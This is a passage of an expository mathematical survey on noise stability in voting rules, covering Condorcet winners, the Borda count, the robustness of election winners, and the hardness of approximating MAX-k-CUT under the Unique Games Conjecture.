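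Isaksson and Mossel solved this problem with a generalisation of Borell's inequality from two Gaussian vectors to any number. Let X_1, …, X_m be standard Gaussian vectors in N dimensions. Suppose that matching coordinates of any two vectors have correlation ρ, with 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1, and that different coordinates are independent. For any sets A_1, …, A_m,

P(X_i ∈ A_i for every i) ≤ P(X_i ∈ H_i for every i),

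where H_1, …, H_m are parallel half-spaces, all facing the same way, and each H_i has the same Gaussian measure as A_i. The name comes from the term *exchangeable*, which describes random variables whose joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them.

To prove the theorem for ρ < 1, start from the joint density of the vectors, which is proportional to

∏_i e^{−c|x_i|²} · ∏_{i<j} e^{a x_i·x_j}, where a = ρ/((1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

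and c is a positive constant. The first product depends only on the lengths of the vectors. With the lengths fixed, the second product depends only on their directions. Since a is not negative, each of its factors grows or stays the same as two directions move closer together.

A generalised form of Riesz's rearrangement inequality applies here. It concerns m independent random points on a sphere, each with its own set. Each configuration of points is weighted by a product of factors, one for each pair, that never increase with the distance between the two points. Replacing every set with a round cap of the same area, with all the caps centred on one common point, cannot lower the weighted chance that each point lies in its own set.

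To get from caps to half-spaces, Isaksson and Mossel add many extra coordinates, which the sets ignore, and project every vector onto the unit sphere. In high dimensions, the first N coordinates of a random point on the sphere, once rescaled, are distributed almost exactly like a standard Gaussian vector. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, so in the limit it becomes a half-space, and the inequality for caps becomes the theorem.

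The same proof works for unequal correlations, provided the inverse of the correlation matrix has no positive off-diagonal entries. It fails for negative ρ because a is then negative and the density is higher for vectors that point away from each other.

In the voting problem, all the sets are the same set A, because every contest uses the same f. Isaksson and Mossel credit an anonymous referee with noticing that this special case of the theorem already follows from Borell's work. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* mentions another approach, which generalises the proof of Majority is Stablest by induction on the number of voters.

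### Majority is optimal for every number of candidates

Take ρ = 1/3 and m = k − 1. Since A has measure 1/2, the best choice is a half-space through the origin, and all the vectors land in it exactly when k − 1 normal variables with pairwise correlation 1/3 are positive. That is the limit for majority. Adding the chances of all k candidates gives Isaksson and Mossel's result: for every k and every ε > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that every neutral rule f with all influences at most τ satisfies

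P(f produces a Condorcet winner) ≤ W_k + ε,

where W_k is the limiting chance under majority.

This result is proved for every k without relying on any conjecture. It is easily confused with Plurality is Stablest because both concern low-influence rules in elections with k candidates, and the same 2009 paper discusses both. But Plurality is Stablest compares two counts and divides space into k sets, while the Condorcet theorem compares k − 1 contests and divides space into two. A half-space and its complement fill the space, so choosing the best set for one outcome leaves the best set for the other. This fails when the plurality problem requires three or more sets, because three or more half-spaces cannot divide the space without overlapping.

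The Condorcet theorem has no adjustable noise level either, because counting rankings fixes the correlation at 1/3. It does not settle any of the open cases of Plurality is Stablest.

Isaksson and Mossel propose a conjecture that combines the two problems. It states that, among divisions of space into three or more sets of equal measure, the simplex partition gives three or more positively correlated Gaussian vectors the best chance of all landing in the same set. The Exchangeable Gaussians Theorem does not prove this, because the conjecture includes the unsolved problem of how the sets fit together.

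An earlier result by Mossel came close to the Condorcet theorem. It bounds the chance of a Condorcet winner by k^{−1+o(1)} + ε, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as k grows. Mossel added the contests one at a time and applied a bound for two correlated functions at each step. This requires the correlation between the next contest and all the previous ones together. If a voter ranks candidate 1 above s of the first r − 1 rivals, the chance that the voter also ranks candidate 1 above the next one is (s + 1)/(r + 1). From this Mossel calculated the correlation as

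√((r − 1)/(3(r + 1))),

which is 1/3 for r = 2 and always below 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Using 1/√3 at every step gives the right power of k, but it overstates most of the correlations. For three candidates the resulting bound is about 1.04, which carries no information. The Exchangeable Gaussians Theorem treats all the contests at once and so gives the exact limit.

### How fast the chance falls

To calculate W_k, write candidate 1's rescaled lead over candidate j as

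N_j = √(1/3)·X + √(2/3)·Z_j,

where X, Z_2, …, Z_k are independent standard normal variables. Any two of these leads share only the term with X, which gives the required correlation of 1/3. X reflects how high the voters place candidate 1 overall, and Z_j is luck in the contest with candidate j. Once X is fixed, the contests are independent, and candidate 1 wins each with probability Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Therefore

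W_k = k·E[Φ(X/√2)^{k−1}].

Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, writes the same quantity as a one-dimensional integral, which is easy to evaluate numerically.

| Candidates | Chance of a Condorcet winner under majority | Chance if coin tosses decided every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.912 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.319 | 0.00004 |
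| 100 | 0.088 | practically 0 |

Majority produces a Condorcet winner far more often than coin tosses would, because a candidate with a high X has an advantage in every contest. With 100 candidates, a Condorcet winner typically has X near 3, which gives a candidate about a 98% chance of winning any one contest.

For large k, Mossel gives the approximation

W_k ≈ 2√(2π)·√(ln k)/k.

It confirms that the earlier bound had the right power of k. The approximation improves slowly as k grows, and at k = 100 it still gives 0.108, while the true value is 0.088.

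All of these figures are limits as the number of voters, n, grows while k stays fixed. Caizergues and colleagues show that a given candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner differs from its limit by an amount of order 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends only on whether n is even or odd. Pittel lets both n and k grow, and shows that if n is much larger than k⁴, the chance of a Condorcet winner differs from W_k by at most a constant times k²/√n, so it still tends to zero as k grows. Pittel asks whether so many voters are necessary.

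To prove this, Pittel uses a device that Sauermann had introduced for small electorates. Each voter gives every candidate an independent random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates by these numbers. Once we fix the n numbers that candidate 1 receives, the contests against different rivals are independent, just as they are in the Gaussian limit when X is fixed. The same model shows that a Condorcet *loser*, who loses every contest, is exactly as likely as a Condorcet winner. (A single-winner rule that never elects such a candidate meets the Condorcet loser criterion.)

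With a fixed number of voters, the chance falls more slowly as k grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, determined the rate for every odd number of voters. With three voters, the chance is about 2.8/√k when k is large, and with five it is of order k^{−2/3}. The exponent approaches −1 as the number of voters increases.

The chance of a Condorcet winner can be very different when rankings are not uniformly random. Sauermann shows that other distributions can make one much less likely, although some authors had suggested that uniformly random rankings were the worst case. For example, if every voter picks one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example at random, each majority in the cycle has about two thirds of the votes, and a large electorate almost never has a Condorcet winner. Caizergues and colleagues describe the opposite case, the Mallows model, in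 which rankings become less likely the more they differ from one reference ranking. Even if this tendency is slight, the candidate at the top of the reference ranking almost always wins every contest once there are enough voters.

### A winner is not a full ranking

With four or more candidates, there can be a Condorcet winner even when the other candidates form a cycle. Requiring a complete ranking without cycles is therefore stricter than requiring a Condorcet winner, and as k grows, such a ranking becomes much less likely than a winner.

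Mossel showed that, in a large electorate, majority produces a complete ranking of k candidates with probability e^{−Θ(k^{5/3})}, so the exponent lies between two constant multiples of −k^{5/3}. A naive estimate would multiply the chance of a winner among k candidates by the chance of a winner among the remaining k − 1, and so on. That product is roughly 1/k!, or e^{−k ln k}, which is far too large. Mossel calls the true rate "quite surprising" and attributes it to a strong negative correlation between having a winner overall and having one among the remaining candidates.

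The exponent 5/3 comes from balancing two costs. Give each candidate a an overall score X_a and each pair a separate luck term Z_ab, all standard normal. The rescaled lead of a over b is then

(X_a − X_b + Z_ab)/√3.

One way to avoid cycles is for the scores to spread over a range of about k^α, so that they decide most contests. For k scores, this has probability about e^{−k^{1+2α}}. If the scores stay within that range, at least about k^{2−α} pairs have scores less than 1 apart. The luck term must then point the right way in each of these contests, which has probability about e^{−k^{2−α}}. Both probabilities are about e^{−k^{5/3}} when α = 1/3.

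Majority may not be the rule most likely to produce a complete ranking. It is optimal with three candidates, because a complete ranking then exists exactly when one candidate beats all others. With four or more, very little is known about which low-influence rule is best.

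## Ranked ballots: the Borda count and other single-winner rules

An election with ranked ballots usually has to name one winner, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. Plurality, which counts only first choices, may still be the rule most likely to elect the same candidate again if some of the rankings are redrawn at random. Many people reject it, however, because it can elect someone who would lose to every rival head to head. Among the low-influence rules that never do this, the Borda count may be the most stable, but the proof covers only three candidates and heavy noise.

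### Plurality on first choices

Each voter draws a random ranking of the k candidates. For a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the corrupted ballot is the same ranking with probability ρ, and otherwise a new one drawn uniformly from all k! rankings. Noise stability, balance and influence are defined as before, with rankings in place of single votes.

The first choice on a redrawn ranking is equally likely to be any candidate, so first choices follow the original noise model with the same ρ. The noise stability of plurality therefore tends to L again.

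If the Standard Simplex Conjecture is true, using voters' full rankings cannot improve on the stability of plurality, so a rule designed only for stability could ignore everything below first place. A ranking is a choice among k! options, so each voter needs k! − 1 Gaussian variables instead of k − 1, but the conjecture covers every dimension.

### A winner who loses every contest

In 1784 Borda gave an example with 21 voters and three candidates, which Doi and Nakamura (2026) retell in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*:

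| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. But the other 13 voters all put A last, so A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 13 votes to 8, which makes A a Condorcet loser.

Borda proposed giving each candidate 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

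- A: 8 × 2 = 16
- B: 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 28
- C: 7 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 19

B wins and A comes last. With k candidates, first place is worth k − 1 points and each lower place one point less.

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. A ballot gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below, so a candidate's Borda score is their total votes across all pairwise contests. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of k − 1 contests, so it has fewer than n(k − 1)/2 points. That is the average score, so another candidate must have more. In the example, the average is 21 and A has 16.

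Plurality and the Borda count are both *scoring rules*, which award fixed points for each place on a ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. Fishburn and Gehrlein stated in 1976 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura also cite calculations for three candidates and 101 voters. When there is a Condorcet loser, plurality elects that candidate 4.7% of the time, while a rule closer to Borda, which awards 1, 0.4 and 0 points, does so 0.1% of the time. Being close to Borda helps on average, but not in every election. Doi and Nakamura prove that for any two different scoring rules other than Borda, there is a list of ballots for which the first rule elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not.

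Instant-runoff voting also avoids Condorcet losers. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. As McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, a Condorcet loser who survived to the last round would lose it, because that round is a pairwise contest. (Ties can create exceptions under some versions of the rule.)

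### The Borda conjecture

In 2022 Heilman conjectured that the Borda count is the most stable balanced low-influence rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. In full, for every k ≥ 3, every ρ from 0 to 1 and every ε > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that every balanced rule f on rankings that satisfies this condition and has all influences at most τ obeys

S_ρ(f) ≤ (the limit of S_ρ for the Borda count) + ε.

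The condition had to matter when voters are random. Requiring that a candidate with more than half of the first choices win would exclude almost nothing, because in a large random electorate with three or more candidates, a candidate almost never gets that many. But a Condorcet loser exists in about 91% of large random elections with three candidates.

To find Borda's limit, we let each ballot contribute one step, which is the sum of the k simplex vectors a_1, …, a_k, each multiplied by the points the ballot gives the corresponding candidate. With three candidates, the ranking 1, 2, 3 contributes 2a_1 + a_2. Since the three vectors sum to zero, this equals a_1 − a_3, which has length √3. The six rankings give six steps, 60 degrees apart, whereas plurality has three steps, 120 degrees apart.

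For any k, a random step has mean zero and variance k²(k + 1)/(12(k − 1)) in every direction (3/2 for three candidates). A kept ballot adds the same step to both counts, while a redrawn ballot adds independent steps to the two counts, so the rescaled endpoints again tend to ρ-correlated Gaussian vectors. As with plurality, the winner is the candidate whose vector is closest in direction to the endpoint, so Borda's noise stability also tends to L.

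Plurality and the Borda count thus have the same limiting stability, L. If Plurality is Stablest holds for some k and ρ, no balanced low-influence rule on rankings can have stability more than ε above L. The Borda count's stability approaches L and the rule never elects a Condorcet loser, so the Borda conjecture holds for the same k and ρ.

The same argument works for any points that are not all equal, so every scoring rule has the limit L. Fishburn and Gehrlein's theorem shows that Borda is the only scoring rule that meets the condition.

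When Heilman made the conjecture, Plurality is Stablest had been proved at fixed positive correlations only for three candidates and extremely small ρ, by Heilman and Tarter. The Borda conjecture therefore followed only in that case. In 2026 Heilman proved the three-candidate case of Plurality is Stablest up to ρ = 2/5. Since the implication works for each ρ separately, the Borda conjecture for three candidates should now also hold for 0 < ρ ≤ 2/5. This is an inference from combining the two results. At ρ = 2/5 a ranking stays the same with probability 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5, so the range covers only elections in which at least half of the ballots change on average.

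At higher correlations, Borell's inequality limits any advantage over the three-candidate Borda count to about 1.6 percentage points, as it does for plurality.

Heilman also adapted the dimension theorem to rules that never elect a Condorcet loser. The best partition needs at most k! + k − 1 dimensions, or eight for three candidates, while Borda uses only two. The bound is larger than in the original theorem because sliding a partition must now preserve the results of the pairwise contests as well as the measures of the sets.

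### Redrawn rankings in simulation

Heilman had thought that instant runoff might be the most stable rule of this kind, until computer simulations suggested otherwise. They estimate how often the winner changes when 1% or 10% of the rankings are redrawn:

| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% | 3 candidates, 10% | 4 candidates, 1% | 4 candidates, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
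| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny–Young | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Kemeny–Young finds the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairwise preferences as possible and elects its top candidate. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise majorities from widest to narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Copeland compares each candidate's pairwise wins and losses.

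Plurality and Borda differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, as expected for rules with the same limit. Instant runoff is clearly less stable than either.

Ties may explain much of Copeland's poor result. When three candidates form a majority cycle, as they do in about 8.8% of large random elections, all three tie. If every count breaks such ties at random, the winner changes in two thirds of these cases, or about 5.9% of all elections, no matter how few ballots are redrawn.

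### When a Condorcet winner must win

A stricter condition is that the rule must elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Borda count fails this condition. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 3 votes to 2 but scores 6 points, while B scores 7 and wins.

Heilman also asks which balanced low-influence rule is most stable among those that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but offers no guess.

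With three candidates, the condition leaves open only how to choose when the majorities form a cycle. Kemeny–Young and ranked pairs both overrule the narrowest of the three majorities. The boundary formula for correlations near 1 shows how much stability this gives up. The weighted boundary consists of

- about 0.399 where two candidates tie with each other and both beat the third;
- about 0.234 inside the region of cycles, where the two narrowest majorities are equal.

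The total is 0.633, compared with 0.598 for the simplex partition. When a small share s of the ballots is redrawn, the winner therefore changes with probability about 0.71√s, compared with 0.68√s for plurality. A rule can therefore always elect a Condorcet winner with at most about 6% more changed results than plurality when errors are rare. Nobody appears to have shown that overruling the narrowest majority is the best way to settle a cycle.

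For s = 1%, the formula gives 7.1%, the same as Heilman's figure for Kemeny–Young. This suggests that the 9.6% for ranked pairs is wrong, because with three candidates ranked pairs and Kemeny–Young elect the same winner unless margins tie.

### Swaps between neighbours

A voter who makes a mistake probably confuses two similar candidates, or hesitates between them, rather than replacing the whole ranking with a random one. Computer scientists model such errors with *Mallows noise*, which replaces a ranking v with a ranking v′ with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn v into v′. At φ = 0 nothing changes, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

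In *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*, Baumeister and Hogrebe (2020) applied this noise to the votes of a given election. They showed that computing a candidate's exact chance of winning is #P-hard under both plurality and Borda, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They used no election data. Studies that measure robustness estimate these chances by sampling.

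In *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020), Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues tested how well winners survive random swaps in voters' rankings. They used 800 synthetic elections, each with 100 voters and 10 candidates. The elections came from many models, including random rankings, votes scattered around a common ranking, and voters who prefer the candidates nearest to them in space. For each election and each number of swaps, they sampled 500 altered elections exactly that many swaps away from the original. They recorded the smallest number of swaps at which the original winner's chance of winning fell below 50%.

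Borda winners usually survived more swaps than plurality winners. For Borda, the most common threshold was 45% of all possible swaps, close to the 50% that complete redrawing produces on average. Plurality thresholds were spread more evenly, with a small peak at 10%. Boehmer and colleagues suggest this is because a rival who is often ranked second can overtake a plurality winner after a few swaps, and because the plurality winner has the most first places to lose. In one election, the candidate who originally came seventh under plurality became the most likely winner after about 10% of the possible swaps.

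The size of the lead was a poor guide. Plurality winners with a lead of 10 votes had thresholds anywhere from 10% to 40%.

A second study, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022), compared five rules under Mallows noise. It measures noise on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete redrawing and 0.5 produces half as many swaps on average. In synthetic elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, Copeland and Borda winners were the most robust, followed by Bucklin, instant runoff and plurality. (Bucklin voting counts down the ballots one place at a time and elects the first candidate to appear on more than half of them.) When the original rankings were completely random, the average threshold was around 0.2 for plurality and instant runoff and around 0.4 for Copeland, Borda and Bucklin.

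The order can change when the electorate splits into two camps with opposite rankings. Suppose just over half of the voters rank ten candidates from 1 to 10 and the rest rank them from 10 to 1. Candidate 1 wins under all five rules. Under Copeland, candidate 2 can win if a few voters in the larger camp swap their top two choices. Instant runoff comes down to candidates 1 and 10. Candidate 1 is much safer there, because candidate 10 must rise nine places on a ballot to gain a vote. The authors don't regard this extra robustness as a merit, because the result depends only on a small difference in the sizes of the camps.

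### Why the two kinds of noise disagree

Plurality is the most stable rule in Heilman's table but the least robust in the main comparison by Boehmer and colleagues in 2022. Copeland ranks higher in the 2022 comparison than in Heilman's table, perhaps partly because the 2022 study counts every candidate tied for first place as a winner. For plurality and Borda, the type of noise matters more than the treatment of ties, for reasons that the Gaussian limit shows.

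Start from random rankings, and let a small share q of the ballots have one pair of neighbours swapped, with every neighbouring pair equally likely. Mallows noise looks like this when φ is small. By symmetry, a scoring rule's two endpoints still tend to a pair of correlated Gaussian vectors, but the correlation now depends on the points:

1 − ρ = q · (average squared gap between neighbouring places) / (sum of squared deviations of the points from their mean).

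With ten candidates, 1 − ρ is 0.123q for plurality and 0.012q for Borda. If one ballot in ten has a swap, the winner changes in about 14% of large elections under plurality but only 4% under Borda. A swap rarely changes a plurality vote, but when it does, it moves a whole vote from one candidate to another. Under Borda, every swap moves one point, a small change when scores range from 0 to 9. With three candidates, 1 − ρ is 0.75q for plurality and 0.5q for Borda, and no other scoring rule does better than Borda.

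Plurality and Borda tie under Heilman's noise because a redrawn ballot is independent of the original. Heilman also considers swapping two randomly chosen candidates anywhere in the ranking, and argues that this leads to an equivalent conjecture with a different noise level. All scoring rules have the same correlation under these swaps too, but Plurality and Borda differ when only adjacent candidates can be swapped.

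### Racing seasons and parliaments

The 2022 study also looked at real contests, but it tested each one only under that contest's own scoring system, so it does not compare plurality, Borda and instant runoff on the same real ballots.

One dataset covers the 38 Formula 1 seasons from 1981 to 2018, with each race treated as a voter who ranks the drivers. The threshold averaged 0.36 and was below 0.1 in eight seasons. The 2007 champion won by a single point. With an average of five random swaps over the whole season, that driver would have had a 22% chance of losing the title.

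For political elections, Boehmer and colleagues treated each constituency as a voter who ranks the parties by their local results, and asked which party wins the most seats. In 1,317 Polish towns and cities that elected councils this way in 2014, the average threshold was 0.78, excluding 124 ties. Only seven winners had a threshold below 0.2. In the town of Ozorków, which had 15 constituencies, 4 of the 87 possible single swaps would have stopped the leading party from winning.

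British general elections from 1974 to 2019 were even more robust. Ten of the twelve had thresholds of at least 0.9, and the two exceptions were both held in 1974. In February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives won 297. Labour would have lost first place with probability 11.7% after about 13 random swaps among the 635 constituencies.

These figures describe particular results, some of them landslides, whereas the theorem averages over random votes that almost always produce a close race. There are also only 15 constituencies or 16 races acting as "voters", so each one has far more influence than the theorem allows.

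A test on individual ranked ballots would also be difficult because many voters do not rank everyone. According to McCune and Wilson, in a typical American ranked-choice election reduced to three candidates, about 35% of voters rank only one. The Borda count then needs a rule for scoring unranked candidates, and the choice of rule can remove its main advantage. Suppose ten voters name only A, six rank B, C, A and five rank C, B, A. A loses to both B and C by 11 votes to 10. If unranked candidates get no points, A still wins, with 20 points against 17 for B and 16 for C. If they share the remaining points equally, B gets 22, C gets 21 and A comes last with 20. Sharing the points equally always keeps a Condorcet loser below the average score.

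## Dividing a graph into three or more parts

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell posed Plurality is Stablest to find out how well an efficient algorithm can divide a graph. MAX-k-CUT is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into k groups so as to cut as many edges as possible, where an edge is cut if its ends are in different groups. For example, seating guests at k tables so that as few quarrelling pairs as possible sit together is a MAX-k-CUT problem. With two groups, the problem is called Max-Cut.

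MAX-k-CUT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe this is impossible (P ≠ NP), so they look for algorithms that come close to the best division. An algorithm has *approximation ratio* α if, on every graph, it cuts at least α times as many edges as the best division does, on average over its random choices. Putting each vertex in a random group cuts each edge with probability 1 − 1/k, so this method has a ratio of at least 1/2 for two groups and 2/3 for three.

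### The Frieze–Jerrum algorithm

In the mid-1990s Goemans and Williamson found a much better algorithm for two groups, and Frieze and Jerrum extended it to k groups. Their algorithm first replaces the groups by vectors. One can describe a division by giving each vertex one of the simplex vectors a_1, …, a_k. Two vertices in the same group have vectors with inner product 1, and two vertices in different groups have vectors with inner product −1/(k − 1). For an edge whose ends have vectors v and w, the expression

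((k − 1)/k) · (1 − v·w)

is therefore 1 if the edge is cut and 0 if not. The algorithm now allows arbitrary unit vectors, in any dimension, as long as no inner product is below −1/(k − 1), and maximises the sum of this expression over all edges. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Its maximum is at least the number of edges in the best cut, because every real division is still allowed.

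The second step uses the vectors to divide the vertices into k groups. The algorithm draws k independent standard Gaussian vectors, one per group, and puts each vertex in the group whose Gaussian vector has the largest inner product with the vertex's own vector.

A vertex's inner products with the k Gaussian vectors are k standard normal scores, and the highest score determines its group. If two vertices' vectors have inner product ρ, their scores from the same Gaussian vector have correlation ρ. In the limit, plurality also picks the winner by the highest of k such scores, so the two vertices share a group with probability L(ρ), plurality's limiting noise stability at correlation ρ.

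For example, suppose we divide four vertices, all joined to each other, into three groups. Two vertices must share a group, so the best division cuts five of the six edges. In the relaxed problem, the best four vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which gives a value of 6 × 8/9 ≈ 5.33. The second step cuts about 4.69 edges on average, compared with 4 for random assignment.

To find the ratio, compare the two steps edge by edge. An edge with inner product ρ contributes (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/k to the relaxed maximum, and the algorithm cuts it with probability 1 − L(ρ). The approximation ratio is therefore at least the smallest value of

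k(1 − L(ρ)) / ((k − 1)(1 − ρ))

for ρ from −1/(k − 1) to 1. For three groups the minimum is at ρ = −1/2, where the edge contributes exactly 1. The closed formula for three candidates gives L(−1/2) ≈ 0.1640, so the ratio is 1 − 0.1640 = 0.8360. Frieze and Jerrum had proved a lower bound of 0.8327, and Goemans and Williamson later found the exact value.

In 2004 de Klerk, Pasechnik and Warners conjectured that the minimum is at the left end, ρ = −1/(k − 1), for every k ≥ 3. García-Soriano and Miyauchi (2026), in *Hermite Brings a Laptop*, proved it with a short argument. L(ρ) is a sum of terms c_m·ρ^m whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Hence

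(1 − L(ρ))/(1 − ρ) = Σ c_m · (1 + ρ + … + ρ^{m−1}).

None of the sums in brackets decreases as ρ grows from −1/2 to 1. With three or more groups, ρ is never below −1/2, so the ratio is smallest at the lowest possible ρ. With two groups, ρ can go down to −1, and the argument fails because 1 + ρ + ρ² decreases as ρ grows from −1 to −1/2. The minimum ratio is then 0.8786, at ρ ≈ −0.689. García-Soriano and Miyauchi also showed that for every k ≥ 3, the algorithm's ratio is no better than the minimum at the lowest possible ρ. Some other efficient algorithm might still do better.

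### A graph whose vertices are elections

To show that no efficient algorithm does better, Khot and colleagues built graphs from elections. With R voters and k candidates, the graph has a vertex for each of the k^R possible lists of votes. The edge between two lists x and y is weighted by the probability that a random list is x and its corrupted copy, at correlation ρ, is y. For three candidates at ρ = −1/2, two lists are joined exactly when they differ in every vote. With ten voters, this graph has 59,049 vertices, each with 1,024 neighbours.

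A division of this graph into k groups assigns each list of votes to one group, so it is a voting rule f. It cuts an edge when the original and corrupted votes give different winners. It therefore cuts a fraction 1 − S_ρ(f) of the total edge weight.

- A dictator rule cuts a share (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/k of the edges, which is all of them at ρ = −1/(k − 1).
- A low-influence rule cuts at most 1 − L(ρ) + ε for negative ρ, if Plurality is Stablest holds at that ρ.

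The dictator's share equals what an edge contributes to the relaxed problem, and plurality's share equals the probability that the Frieze–Jerrum algorithm cuts the edge. Plurality's share divided by the dictator's is therefore the same function of ρ as before, with the same minimum. If some low-influence rule cut noticeably more than plurality, the graph would no longer show that the algorithm is the best possible.

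Anyone who recognises this graph can divide it with a dictator rule, so it is not a hard input by itself. Khot and colleagues made a hard input by combining many copies of it, so that choosing matching dictators in all the copies requires solving another hard problem.

### Unique Games

The other problem is Unique Games. Each variable must receive one of R labels, and each constraint links two variables. The constraint matches their labels one to one, so for each label of the first variable, exactly one label of the second satisfies it. An example is x − y = 4 modulo 7. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each label for one variable, following the constraints to the other variables, and repeating this for any parts of the instance not connected to that variable.

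This method fails if even a few constraints cannot be satisfied. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε.

Buhai and colleagues use a version in which the variables form two sets, U and V, and every constraint links a variable in U to one in V. Starting from such an instance, the reduction gives each variable v in V its own copy of the k^R lists, with one voter for each label. To draw a random edge:

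1. Pick a random variable u in U and two of its neighbours, v and w, at random.
2. Draw a random list of votes x and a corrupted copy y at correlation ρ.
3. Reorder the votes in x according to the constraint between u and v, and the votes in y according to the constraint between u and w.
4. Join the first list in v's copy to the second list in w's copy.

If some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, we can divide each copy by the dictator rule of the voter who corresponds to that variable's label. When the constraints from u to v and from u to w both hold, the reordering makes the two dictators the same voter in x and y. The division therefore cuts at least a fraction (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/k − 2ε of the edges.

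Now suppose instead that some division cuts more than a 1 − L(ρ) + η share of the edges, for a fixed η > 0 and a negative ρ. The division gives a voting rule f_v for every v in V. For each u, averaging the rules of its neighbours, after matching their voters to u's labels, gives a fuzzy rule g_u. The share of edges left uncut is the average of S_ρ(g_u) over all u, so S_ρ(g_u) is less than L(ρ) by at least η/2 for a noticeable share of the variables u. If Plurality is Stablest holds at this ρ, some voter has influence greater than τ on each such g_u, and u gets the label of that voter.

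Because g_u is an average, the matching voter must also have influence of at least τ/2 on the rules of at least a τ/2 share of u's neighbours. The label of each v in V is chosen at random from a list of the voters who are influential in its rule. If these lists are short, the labelling satisfies a share of the constraints that depends on k, ρ and η but not on R. This share exceeds ε when ε is small enough. So if no labelling satisfies more than a share ε of the constraints, no division cuts more than 1 − L(ρ) + η.

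Keeping the lists short takes one more idea, because under some rules every voter is influential. For example, if candidate 1 of two wins whenever an even number of people vote for candidate 2, every vote is decisive. The proof therefore counts only the influence that comes from terms of degree at most some fixed d. For each candidate, these low-degree influences add up to at most d, so only a limited number of voters can have a large low-degree influence. Isaksson and Mossel proved a stronger form of their link between voting rules and Gaussian partitions, which requires only the low-degree influences to be small, and they call this form crucial for this application.

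An algorithm with a ratio above the minimum could tell the two kinds of graph apart, and so solve an NP-hard problem.

### Two groups and three groups

For Max-Cut, the reduction uses ρ ≈ −0.689. Dictators then cut 84.5% of the edges and majority cuts 74.2%, a ratio of 0.8786. Majority Is Stablest has been proved, so if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm is the best possible for two groups.

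*On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (Ghoshal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit of 0.8786 for Max-Cut on graphs whose vertices split into three groups with no edges inside any group. The limit holds even when the algorithm knows the groups, which immediately solve MAX-3-CUT. The proof uses three copies of the two-candidate graph, with edges only between different copies. A division may use a different rule on each copy, so the proof needs a new version of Majority is Stablest to show that using majority on all three is best.

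For three groups, the reduction needs the conjecture only at ρ = −1/2. Before 2026 the best substitute was Borell's inequality, which guarantees that both points fall in group i with probability at least Γ_ρ(μ_i), where μ_i is the group's Gaussian measure. Since Γ_ρ is convex, the sum of these bounds is smallest when all the measures are equal. At ρ = −1/2 this leaves at least 14.0% of the edges uncut, compared with plurality's 16.4%. An algorithm with a ratio of up to 0.860 therefore remained possible, even assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

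Without that assumption, much less was known. In 1996 researchers showed that achieving a ratio above 101/102 for MAX-3-CUT is NP-hard. By 2014 others had lowered this limit to 16/17, or about 0.941.

Heilman's theorem for three candidates covers ρ = −1/2. In August 2026 Heilman used it to show that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, achieving any approximation ratio above 0.8360 is NP-hard. This threshold is exactly the ratio that the Frieze–Jerrum algorithm achieves, so the result completes the three-group case of the plan that Khot and colleagues began in 2004. It also holds for unweighted graphs, because an earlier theorem shows that the weighted and unweighted problems are equally hard to approximate.

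### The Unique Games Conjecture becomes a theorem

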